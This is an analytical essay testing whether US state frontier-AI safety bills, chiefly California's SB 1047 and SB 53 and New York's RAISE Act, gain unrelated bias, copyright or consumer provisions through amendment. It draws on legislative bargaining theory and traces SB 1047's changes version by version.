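# Whether catastrophic-risk AI bills pick up bias, copyright and consumer provisions

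## The claim and how bill texts can test it

Since 2024, legislators in several American states have written bills to prevent disasters that the most powerful artificial intelligence models might cause. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the first to draw national attention. California enacted a milder successor, SB 53, a year later, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. The main duties in these frontier-safety bills concern catastrophic risk from a small class of very large models. Critics predict that people with other complaints about AI will add duties on bias, copyright and consumer protection to bills meant to prevent mass-casualty events.

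Legislatures publish each version of a bill, so we can check whether frontier-safety bills gain unrelated provisions before they reach the governor, as critics predict, or whether amendments narrow them. Provisionally, amendments mostly narrow them, and the critics have a better case when they point to bills that covered several subjects when filed.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk in law

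A frontier model is one of the largest general-purpose AI models. The usual legal test appears in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The model must be a foundation model, meaning that it is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. Its training, including later fine-tuning, must also have used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024), that was at least ten times the computation used to train any model on the market in May 2024, and such a training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

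Catastrophic risk also has a numerical threshold. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage above one billion dollars, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 1047 used a threshold of 500 million dollars for some of its harms. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Peter Salib, 2025) defended a version of New York's RAISE Act with thresholds of 100 deaths or one billion dollars. A biased loan decision would not meet any of these definitions, however many people it affected.

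Laws on biased decisions usually regulate automated decision systems, which a document of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defines as computational processes that issue a simplified output such as a score. A bank that ranks loan applicants with such a system, or an employer that ranks job-seekers, can treat a protected group worse because the training data were unrepresentative. The duty to prevent this usually falls on the bank or the employer when it uses the system, which may be very small. A frontier-safety duty instead falls on the company that trained the model, often before anyone has used it. The two kinds of law don't always divide this neatly. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, complained that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination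 reaches beyond the business making the decision. Still, if a bill began with one kind of duty and ended with both, its text would show that its subject had changed.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

A state bill begins when a member introduces it in one chamber of the legislature. A committee that handles the subject holds a hearing and can amend the text, and a fiscal committee often does the same. The whole chamber then votes. The second chamber goes through the same steps, and if it changes anything, the first chamber has to agree before the bill goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. New York also uses chapter amendments, which are later bills containing changes that the governor demanded as a condition of signing the original.

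SB 1047 shows how a bill can gain or lose clauses at each committee stage. It passed the California Senate almost unanimously in May 2024, and the Foundation for American Innovation expected significant amendments in the Assembly. In June an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protection, which the bill then gained, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Appropriations Committee made the last large set of changes, many of them along lines suggested by the AI company Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024). Lawmakers had until August 31 to pass the bill, and the governor had until the end of September to decide on it (Fortune, 2024). Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's history, gives the final votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor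 Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### What the critics predict

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed SB 1047, stated the worry most sharply just after that veto. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked on X whether people concerned with existential risk should now join a "popular front" for an "Omnibus AI Bill" that would contain SB 1047 and add rules on "union concerns, actor concerns, disinformation, AI ethics, current safety". Ball answered that this would be an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders and all the rest". Astral Codex Ten reprints both posts. Ball thought he had seen the start of such an alliance in the last weeks of the SB 1047 debate, when a co-sponsor, the youth group Encode Justice, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He believed many of these allies did not care about catastrophic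 risk and simply disliked AI.

In its strongest form, the argument is that a narrow safety bill has too few supporters to pass alone, that the additional supporters it could attract want other provisions, and that the bill will eventually have to include them. Ball did not present this as inevitable. He urged safety advocates instead to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits or whistleblower protection.

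Politicians have made looser versions of the claim. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Senator Ted Cruz described a single "new bureaucracy" meant to stop disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". Sacks said on a podcast that state laws were encouraging "woke AI", and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that he cited SB 53 and Colorado's legislation together.

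These complaints imply different predictions, and bill texts can test some better than others. Wiblin's omnibus would be *bundling*, the inclusion of several distinct subjects in a bill from its introduction. *Accretion* is the later addition of provisions unrelated to the bill's original purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation used "mission creep" to criticize a clause that extended SB 1047 to models of "similar performance" below the computing threshold, which would have put more models under the same duties. Ball's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, concerns what happens after enactment, when officials might "gradually become regulators of downstream AI use". None of these passages contains an explicit prediction that amendments will add a copyright clause to a safety bill, though Ball's account of coalitions supports that prediction as well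 as it supports the prediction of an omnibus.

A separate complaint is that states are considering too many AI bills. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* counted 1,000 AI-related bills in the states. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" in a post reported in Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). The complaint may be fair for a company that has to follow fifty legislatures, but the number of bills is not evidence that catastrophic-risk bills pick up other provisions. A state can pass a dozen AI laws in one session that each cover a single subject. Newsom's veto message, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, praised other bills from that session on misinformation, deepfakes, online privacy and the workforce. Those subjects had reached him in separate bills rather than as additions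 to SB 1047.

Salib defends the opposite prediction, arguing that SB 1047 and RAISE were far better targeted than the average AI bill and that criticism made SB 1047 tighter. After complaints that early drafts were vague about when a model had caused a disaster, the sponsors excluded cases in which it merely repeated information available elsewhere. This is *narrowing*, an amendment that removes duties, weakens them, or reduces the number of parties or harms covered. Members of Congress who opposed the bill complained to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it was "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks like misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes", according to The Nation (2024). The bill was therefore under open pressure to cover more subjects, but it had not yet been widened in response.

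### Coding the provisions

A fair test has to record what each provision is about and when it arrived. Four subject categories are enough:

- A catastrophic-risk duty requires a developer to assess or reduce the risk itself. SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework is one.
- A *supporting provision* serves the catastrophic-risk purpose without being a safety duty itself. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and audits belong here.
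- An adjacent public programme spends public effort on AI without regulating developers. The standard example is CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that appears in both California bills.
- An unrelated provision deals with bias, copyright, consumer protection or children, for reasons that do not depend on catastrophic risk.

Each provision then gets a timing code: present at introduction, added later, or removed. An unrelated provision counts as accretion if it was added by amendment and as bundling if it was there from the start. A supporting provision added by amendment, like the stronger whistleblower protection in SB 1047, is neither, even though it makes the bill longer.

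The categories are useful only if both sides accept the boundary between them, and the two sides draw it in much the same place. In another statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said he had a hard time seeing misinformation and discrimination as existential risks. In an interview with Lawfare, Wiener distinguished the catastrophic risk his legislation dealt with from algorithmic discrimination, job losses and harmful chatbots.

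Stringency needs a separate column from subject matter. Amendments to SB 1047 changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" in its definition of harm, which made liability harder to establish but did not change the bill's subject. A doubled fine or a shorter deadline would make a bill stricter, also without changing its subject. Without a separate column, a critic can count a tougher penalty as proof of accretion, and a supporter can count a softer one as proof against it. Ball himself wrote late in the process, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, that after many revisions the bill's "basic structure remains the same". He meant this as a criticism, but it suggests that the bill had not filled up with new subjects.

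Any set of coding rules still requires some judgement. A keyword search would flag the legislative findings at the start of SB 53 because they mention protecting consumers, but findings place no duty on anyone. Names can also mislead. The amended SB 1047 dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and gave several responsibilities to a nine-member board and an existing agency instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, a hostile account, held that the division was "eliminated in name only". A coder should track powers rather than names, and record a removal only for powers that disappeared.

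The hardest provisions to code could fit more than one category. SB 53 makes every frontier developer publish a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It is reasonable to code this as a supporting provision, because large developers must put summaries of their risk assessments in the same report. But it also resembles a product label, so someone else could call it consumer information. An early version of SB 1047 required uniform prices for computing power, which has an even weaker link to catastrophe. It is best to count such provisions both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

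### An invented bill in three versions

Suppose a senator introduces a bill with eight provisions. Three are catastrophic-risk duties: publish a safety plan, test models for weapons capabilities, and keep the ability to shut a model down. Three are supporting provisions: report incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers, and hire an outside auditor each year. The seventh creates a public computing cluster, and the eighth requires chatbots to tell consumers that they are machines.

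In committee, the senator drops the shutdown duty, adds a whistleblower hotline, and accepts a colleague's requirement that employers audit hiring software for bias. The deadline for incident reports goes from 72 hours to 15 days. Before the final vote, amendments remove the outside audit and the chatbot notice, and halve the fine for a missing safety plan.

| Subject | Introduced | After committee | Final |
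|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk duty | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Supporting provision | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Adjacent public programme | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated provision | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Between the first and last columns, the bill shrank from eight provisions to seven, and the number of unrelated provisions stayed at one. These net counts hide an accretion, because an amendment added the bias audit, which survived, while the chatbot notice, a bundled provision, was removed. Percentages are more misleading, since the unrelated share rises from one in eight to one in seven only because the bill has fewer other provisions. A sound test has to be able to report both that the bill narrowed overall and that it accreted once, so the useful record is the list of changes: two additions, one of them unrelated; three removals, one of them unrelated; and two reductions in stringency.

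Counts also depend on how the coder divides the text into provisions. SB 53's framework duty lists ten matters that the framework must address, so it can be counted as one provision or ten. Either choice works for comparing versions of a single bill if the coder applies it to every version, but comparing totals between bills is much less reliable.

### What the texts leave out

Bill versions show when a clause was added but little about why. Some of the most relevant bargaining happens before the first version exists. CalCompute was the idea of Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group, and according to Astral Codex Ten, someone made a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety advocates' in one bill. When the group's California arm, Economic Security California Action, lamented the veto in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support*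 (2024), it still described SB 1047 as safety guardrails plus a public cloud. CalCompute was already in the bill at introduction, so comparing versions from that point on can't explain why it was included.

Bill texts also don't record demands that sponsors refused in private. If the actors' union asked for a clause on digital likenesses and the sponsors said no, the published texts would look the same as if nobody had asked. This matters because a bill whose sponsors refused ten demands is better evidence about the next bill than one whose sponsors faced none. Letters, hearing records and interviews reveal some of these refusals. Bills that nobody filed are harder to trace. A sponsor who expects a safety bill to attract unwanted provisions may never introduce it, and the bills left to study would then be the ones least prone to pick them up.

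The small number of cases also limits what the test can show. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, names five state frontier bills, in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts; SB 1047 makes six. If each bill had an independent chance *p* of gaining an unrelated provision, the probability that none of the six did would be (1 − *p*)^6, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.39. Finding no unrelated provisions in any of the six would therefore be compatible with accretion in more than a third of future bills. Independence is also a generous assumption, since states borrow one another's language, and six bills that share a source provide less evidence than six written separately.

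## Why a bill might gain or lose provisions

Six bills are too few to establish a rate, so it helps to consider legislators' incentives before looking at what they did. A sponsor who is short of votes can soften a duty that worries undecided members or add something they want. In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, an economic analysis of legislative bargaining, Gilbert calls the softening a substantive compromise and the addition a length compromise. Substantive compromises produce narrowing, and length compromises produce accretion if the added provision is unrelated to the bill's purpose.

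### Buying votes

A sponsor may add another group's provision in return for its votes, which political scientists call vote trading, or logrolling. Gilbert's example has three legislators and three policies, which we can relabel as a safety duty, a bias audit and a copyright rule. Each legislator gains 20 units of satisfaction from a different policy and loses 2 and 3 units from the other two. If the policies are voted on separately, each fails by two votes to one. If a single bill contains all three, every legislator gains 20 − 2 − 3 = 15 units, and the bill passes unanimously.

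With the same numbers, the trading may stop early. The legislator who wants the safety duty and the one who wants the bias audit could leave copyright out, gain 18 and 17, and outvote the third, who would lose 5. A sponsor therefore has reason to trade for only the votes she needs, which would produce a bill short of an omnibus covering every complaint about AI. SB 1047 finished with eight votes more than a simple majority in each chamber. At that point its sponsor had little reason to trade for more votes, though he may have traded for some before the bill was public.

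Legislators can also trade votes across bills. A member who wants a deepfake law can vote for the safety bill in return for a later vote on her own bill. Gilbert considers this riskier than a trade within one bill, because the second bill may never reach a vote or the partner may back out, but he thinks stable coalitions can manage it. Neither bill's text would show that a trade had taken place.

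Labour, artists' and children's groups can support a bill with witnesses, letters and members who call their representatives. In return, a union might ask for limits on automated management, actors for control over digital copies of their voices, and a children's group for rules on chatbots. Groups might also support a bill without asking for anything. If Ball was right that many of SB 1047's late allies simply disliked AI, any bill that burdened AI companies would have appealed to them, and the sponsor didn't need to add provisions to win their support.

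### Hitching a ride

A rider is an unpopular provision that passes because it is attached to a popular bill. Gilbert distinguishes riders from vote trades because a rider's opponents get nothing for accepting it. In his example, three members of a ten-member legislature control the committee. The other seven value the main measure at 5 and the rider at −4. They would prefer the measure alone, but if they can't remove the rider, they will still vote for the package because it leaves them 1 unit better off than no bill. Riders survive more easily when members are short of time. Gilbert cites an estimate that state legislatures often give final approval to 30 to 40 percent of a session's bills in its last week.

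The best evidence of how much it helps a bill to be attached to a larger one comes from Congress. In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) studied omnibus bills, which combine measures from many policy areas around a core that most members support. He found that congressional leaders attached 511 (16 percent) of the 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994 to omnibus bills. Of those 511, 98 percent became law, compared with 28 percent of the others. The practice has since grown. According to the Niskanen Center's *We need to change how we evaluate*, the two Congresses that sat from 2019 to 2022 each passed between 300 and 400 standalone laws, while more than 1,000 other bills became law as parts of those laws.

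Attachment may not account for the whole difference in those success rates, because leaders chose what to attach. The rates still explain why a group whose own bill has stalled would look for another bill to attach its provisions to, but a frontier-safety bill is a poor choice. The Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* compares an omnibus bill to the last train out of the station, because Congress has to pass it before going home. A state faces no shutdown if it fails to regulate frontier models. A copyright group that attached its clause to SB 1047 would also have taken on that bill's opponents in addition to its own.

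Krutz also expected leaders to attach prominent measures to other bills less often, since members want a proper say on them. Only two of his 511 attached bills concerned civil rights, civil liberties or minority issues, the category closest to algorithmic discrimination. That may be because Congress considered few such bills, but it is no evidence that bias provisions are especially likely to be attached to other bills.

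### The everything-bagel criticism

Klein (2023) raised a more general version of the worry in *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, arguing that liberal governments load so many worthy goals onto one project that it may achieve none of them. His main example was Tahanan, a building of 145 studio flats for homeless people in San Francisco. Private money let its developers avoid many city requirements, and they finished in three years for under $400,000 a unit. Comparable public projects typically took six years or longer and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a unit. He found a similar pattern in the federal programme to subsidize semiconductor factories, which asked applicants for plans on childcare, diverse suppliers and the climate.

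Klein accepted that adding goals is sometimes right, but complained that governments keep adding requirements and seldom remove any. Noahpinion's *Industrial policy doesn't have to succeed right away* describes this habit as a way of rewarding many interest groups at once, which is close to vote trading. Parent, in *Poppy Bagel Liberalism*, reports that sponsors defend the additions as necessary to win key committee votes or calm opponents, and he thinks they are often right that the bill would have failed otherwise. Some groups also want the goals combined for their own sake. According to Slow Boring's *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once*, the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, publicly defended the approach after Klein's column.

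Klein's criticism is harder to apply to AI safety bills than it first appears. Most of his examples are conditions on public money, and officials wrote the semiconductor conditions after Congress had passed the law. A frontier-safety bill mainly imposes duties on private companies, so its sponsor has fewer grants to attach conditions to. It can also be unclear what counts as an addition. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, regarded childcare as a supporting provision. She told Klein it was part of building factories, because the industry could not find enough construction workers without recruiting women. Klein found this reasoning persuasive for workforce training and much less so for supplier diversity.

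### Why provisions come out

Adding a subject to a bill is worthwhile only if it gains more support than it loses. Vote trading works in Gilbert's example because each legislator only mildly dislikes the other policies. If the copyright rule made the safety legislator 25 units worse off instead of 3, because AI companies employ many of his constituents, the combined bill would leave him 7 units worse off than no bill, and as sponsor he would refuse the trade.

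Adding a bias provision to a frontier-safety bill could create many new opponents. Bias duties usually fall on whoever uses a system, so a bill that had covered only a few AI developers would also cover banks, hospitals and employers, each with its own lobbyists. The bill might also need approval from another committee. Krutz describes an airport programme that, considered alone, had to go through nine committees across the two chambers of Congress. Leaders avoided this in 1982 by attaching the programme to a popular tax bill, but the sponsor of a contested state bill can't count on similar help from leaders.

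Catastrophic-risk bills face pressure to drop provisions even when none have been added. A few companies bear most of the cost of a frontier-safety duty, so each has reason to pay people to go through the bill clause by clause. The benefit of lower catastrophic risk is spread across the public, and no individual gains enough to do the same. We should therefore expect companies to seek specific changes to liability, audits and deadlines. In the comments on Ball's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in Hyperdimensional, one reader similarly argued that the technology industry could send lobbyists and threaten to leave California. Ball replied that leaving would not help, because SB 1047 applied to anyone distributing a model in the state. Another reader thought a company could still put pressure on legislators by withholding its model from Californians, though this would be expensive.

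### The governor's terms

The governor can also demand cuts. Gilbert reports that 43 governors can veto individual items, but in 42 of those states the power covers only spending bills. A governor who likes a safety framework but dislikes a bias clause in the same bill must therefore sign or veto the whole bill. Legislators can exploit this by putting a clause the governor dislikes into a bill the governor is unwilling to veto. This is risky when the governor already has doubts about the main bill, as Newsom did about SB 1047. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the bill's 49 votes in the Assembly were five short.

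Governors can also cause a bill to gain provisions. They lead their parties and propose the state budget, and Gilbert notes that they use this influence to arrange vote trades of their own. A governor whose child-safety proposal has stalled could demand its passage in exchange for signing another bill. The veto gives her bargaining power, but whether she uses it to shorten or lengthen a bill depends on her own preferences.

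New York's governor has unusual leverage. The state constitution gives her 10 days to act on a bill, or 30 once the legislature has adjourned. That period starts only when legislators deliver the bill, and by custom they wait until she asks for it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that passed in June 2023. Governor Kathy Hochul did not request it until December 22, and then vetoed it.

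Before signing a bill, New York Governor Kathy Hochul can negotiate chapter amendments, which are changes the legislature agrees to pass after she signs the original. The legislature is not legally required to pass them, but according to MultiState, no legislature has broken such an agreement. The amendments can make technical changes, alter a threshold, or substantially weaken the bill. As of June 2025, Hochul had used them on roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any predecessor. That figure covers chapter amendments of every kind, so it does not show how often they weakened a bill. RAISE later went through the same process.

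### Single-subject rules

Many state constitutions try to prevent vote trades and riders by limiting each bill to one subject. CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024) counts 43 states with some version of the rule. Most also require the bill's title to state the subject. The positions below, for eight states with notable AI bills, come from Gilbert's survey, except New York's, which follows the wording of the state constitution.

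| State | One-subject limit on ordinary bills | Title must state the subject |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois | Yes | No |
| Nebraska | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee | Yes | Yes |
| Utah | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Apparently only private and local bills | For the bills covered |
| Connecticut | No | No |

New York's position is unclear. Gilbert lists it among the states that adopted a general rule in the 1840s, but Article III, section 15 of its constitution refers to private and local bills. On that wording, the rule doesn't cover a statewide law such as RAISE. Connecticut has no such rule, and its SB 5 combines several AI subjects.

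Where a single-subject rule applies, courts seldom enforce it strictly. Gilbert's database search found 8,787 cases since 1844. He read the cases from three states to check the search's accuracy, and reported that challenges succeeded 22 percent of the time in Nevada, 14 percent in South Carolina and 7 percent in Utah. Briffault's *The Single-Subject Rule* likewise finds that state courts have mostly read "subject" broadly and rejected most challenges, although they have found more violations in recent decades.

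Limiting a bill to one subject is difficult because a subject can be defined narrowly or broadly. A justice of California's Supreme Court observed in 2002 that almost any two measures share a subject if someone defines it abstractly enough. Illinois courts ask whether a bill's provisions have a "natural and logical connection". A safety framework for frontier models, a bias audit for hiring software and a copyright rule for training data all regulate artificial intelligence, and a legislature could say so in the title. I expect most courts would accept that as a single subject.

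In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the Safe Neighborhoods Law, a measure against gangs, drugs and other problems, for violating the rule that a bill cover only one subject. But the rule seems much better suited to keeping a highway contract out of an AI bill than another kind of AI regulation. It may also have some effect before any case reaches court, if drafters warn sponsors against doubtful combinations, but litigation figures can't measure that.

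### What the record should show

These arguments lead to different expectations about when provisions change and who changes them:

- If sponsors are buying votes, unrelated provisions should appear before close votes, and the groups that wanted them should then endorse the bill or drop their opposition.
- Riders should appear late, on bills that already look safe, without any visible change in support.
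- On Klein's account, additions should pile up from version to version with few deletions. It would count against him if sponsors regularly removed as much as they added.
- If opposition and lobbying matter more, later versions should have fewer or weaker duties. The cuts should match objections in companies' letters and come mainly in committee or in negotiations with the governor.
- If single-subject rules have much effect on AI bills, bundling should be more common in Connecticut and New York than in the other six states. A small difference would fit the view that AI counts as one subject.

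We can't determine from theory which of these pressures is stronger, because that depends on how many votes a bill lacks and how much each group cares. We also can't infer motives from the text, since an opponent hoping to split the bill's supporters might add the same bias clause that an ally would request. Timing and public endorsements help identify the motive, but some cases will remain ambiguous.

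It is also unclear how long to keep looking for changes. Another of Ball's readers argued that passing a modest law now might prevent a broader and worse one after a future scandal, and Ball called this a reasonable concern. If the reader is right, a narrow safety law's main effect could be to keep broader bills from being introduced, which comparing versions of a bill would not reveal.

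## California's SB 1047, version by version

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Legislators amended it repeatedly between those dates, as technology companies pressed for cuts and a growing coalition pushed for passage. Legislators never added a duty on bias, copyright or consumer protection. The first version contained a rule on prices that had little to do with catastrophes, but Wiener dropped it in August. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, is harder to classify because legislators added some labour and consumer-advocacy language to its terms over the summer.

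The table shows the bill at its main stages. The last row lists changes legislators made between the June 18 hearing and final passage.

| Stage in 2024 | Added | Removed or reduced | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7: introduced | Safety determination, safety protocol, shutdown capability, incident reports, customer checks by computing clusters, Frontier Model Division, CalCompute, uniform public prices | | |
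| March 20 to April 16: Senate committees | | Safety determination becomes optional; fewer outside standards bind developers; Attorney General may sue but no longer has to | "Positive safety determination" becomes "limited duty exemption" |
| June 5 to June 18: Assembly privacy committee | Outside audits from 2028; five-member Board of Frontier Models | Models costing under $100 million to train; models covered only for "similar performance" | Exemption abolished, so every covered model carries the full duties; Division moves to another agency |
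| August 15: Wiener's amendments | Published safety protocols and audit reports; four more board seats; penalties for dishonest auditors | Frontier Model Division; penalty of perjury; uniform prices; fines for harmless violations | "Reasonable assurance" becomes "reasonable care"; CalCompute moves to the University of California |
| By final passage, August 28 and 29 | Wider whistleblower protection; labour and consumer advocates among those eligible to plan CalCompute | | Annual audits start in 2026 |

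### The bill as introduced

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), turned on a decision that a developer had to make before training a covered model, which was the bill's term for a frontier model. The developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", with a reasonable margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause one of the following harms, and if the harm would have been significantly harder to cause without it:

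- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- another threat to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The last item is open-ended, and some version of it stayed in the bill to the end. It is the only part of the definition that might have covered a different kind of harm, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, without an amendment. But that harm would have had to threaten public safety on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

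A developer that could rule out these capabilities could certify this to the state under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that couldn't had to protect the model against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that named specific tests. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of one of the harms remained. It had to test the model after training, and it had to certify its compliance every year.

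Developers also had to report safety incidents. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to find out who their customers were and whether a customer planned to use a covered model. This rule covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a customer would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, so the checks applied to facilities where someone could realistically train a frontier model. Whistleblower protection was in the bill by March 20 at the latest. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the version of that date, describes a ban on retaliating against employees who reported violations to the Attorney General.

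The bill also created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology. By April the bill gave the Division fourteen numbered tasks, which are listed in a later text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Most concerned safety, such as issuing guidance, publishing anonymized incident reports and advising on what would count as an AI emergency. Two were partly economic: monitoring "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models" along with safety risks, and appointing a committee on open-source AI that would consider incentives such as tax credits.

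The bill's sponsors help explain its economic provisions. Two of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, campaigned on AI risk. The third was Economic Security California, whose parent organization had come up with CalCompute. In the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the group's director, Teri Olle, complained that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated the AI market. The announcement also acknowledged that the safety duties "won't address all of AI's risks and harms", so Wiener had chosen a limited subject for regulation from the start. But he also wanted to give smaller organizations access to the computing power that large companies controlled.

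### The rule on prices

According to the same announcement, the bill would require cloud companies and frontier developers "to provide transparent pricing and avoid price discrimination". Under the April text, anyone selling access to a covered model had to publish a uniform price schedule for each level of quality and quantity, and could not engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or deciding who got access. The same rule applied to operators of computing clusters, but they could still give free or discounted time to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers.

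Suppose two startups each wanted to rent a thousand chips for a month. Under this rule, the cloud company would have had to charge both the published price, even if one was a favoured partner. It could have charged a customer renting fifty thousand chips less per chip, because the published prices could vary with quantity. The rule would have protected business customers from unequal treatment, but it has no clear link to preventing a biological attack.

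It is more reasonable to code the rule as a competition provision that Wiener bundled into the bill at introduction than as a supporting provision. Cheaper and more predictable computing would help independent safety researchers, but the bill's findings present access for academic researchers and startups as a matter of innovation.

The discrimination clause governed how a seller treated its customers. A keyword search would flag it as a bias provision, but it placed no limit on how a model treated a job applicant or a borrower. Because it banned only "unlawful" discrimination, it seems to have added little to the civil rights and competition law that already applied to those sellers, and the substantial new duty was to publish a price schedule.

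The rule stayed in the bill for about six months. It appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March version and in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the June 18 hearing. Wiener removed it on August 15, after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences. The version the legislature sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), omits it and skips from section 22604 to section 22606.

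Critics can fairly cite the pricing rule as an example of bundling. But lawmakers dropped it once companies objected, which is evidence against the idea that unrelated provisions only accumulate. No one seems to have supported the bill only on the condition that the rule stayed in, and Economic Security California still defended SB 1047 after the veto.

### What the committees changed

The Senate's amendments in the spring mostly gave developers more leeway. The first version required developers to determine whether their models qualified for an exemption, but by April 16 that assessment was optional. The guidance that developers had to follow no longer included standards recognized by academic and nonprofit experts. The Attorney General, who originally had to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, could now choose whether to sue. The Senate passed the bill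 32 to 1 on May 21.

Two weeks later, Wiener amended it again. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributed these changes to industry groups' concerns. By the June 18 hearing, the bill covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and models made by substantially retraining one of those. It no longer included the clause on models of "similar performance", which the Foundation for American Innovation had called mission creep.

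The Assembly committee then made the bill stricter in other ways. It proposed to abolish the exemption that let developers avoid the safety duties by certifying that their models were harmless. From 2028, developers would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee also proposed a Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, with one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two chosen by legislative leaders. The Division would move to the Government Operations Agency and, from 2027, could update the computing threshold.

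These changes made the bill longer, as critics predict, but only by giving the state more ways to regulate the same risk. An audit checks whether a developer has followed its safety protocol, and the board would have overseen the officials who set the threshold.

This is more telling because the committee has consumer protection in its name and regularly deals with bills on privacy and automated decisions. Its analysis opened with an open letter from employees of AI companies that listed "further entrenchment of existing inequalities" and misinformation among the dangers of AI, alongside human extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis had also begun with privacy, inequality and misinformation before turning to the bill's narrower aim. Both committees therefore knew of other harms, and the Assembly committee could have proposed a duty on any of them, but it proposed audits and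 a board instead.

Wiener also promised the committee further work on enforcement, whistleblowers and the board, and on placing CalCompute within the state's university system. The bill was due next in the Assembly Judiciary Committee. By the time it reached the governor, its whistleblower protection was much broader. Employees could report to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General, and contractors' staff were also protected. Workers could report a dangerous model even if it was too small for the bill's other duties to apply and their employer had broken no law. The danger still had to be one of the catastrophic harms in the bill's definition.

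The final text also replaced the certificate with an annual audit and moved the start date from 2028 up to 2026. So not all of the summer amendments favoured industry, although most accounts of the period emphasize the concessions.

### The August cuts

The largest concessions came on August 15, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The amendments were meant to make it more palatable to Silicon Valley, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that week. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the most detailed list. The fund was one of the bill's sponsors, so Calvin had reason to make the bill sound moderate, but the final text confirms the main items.

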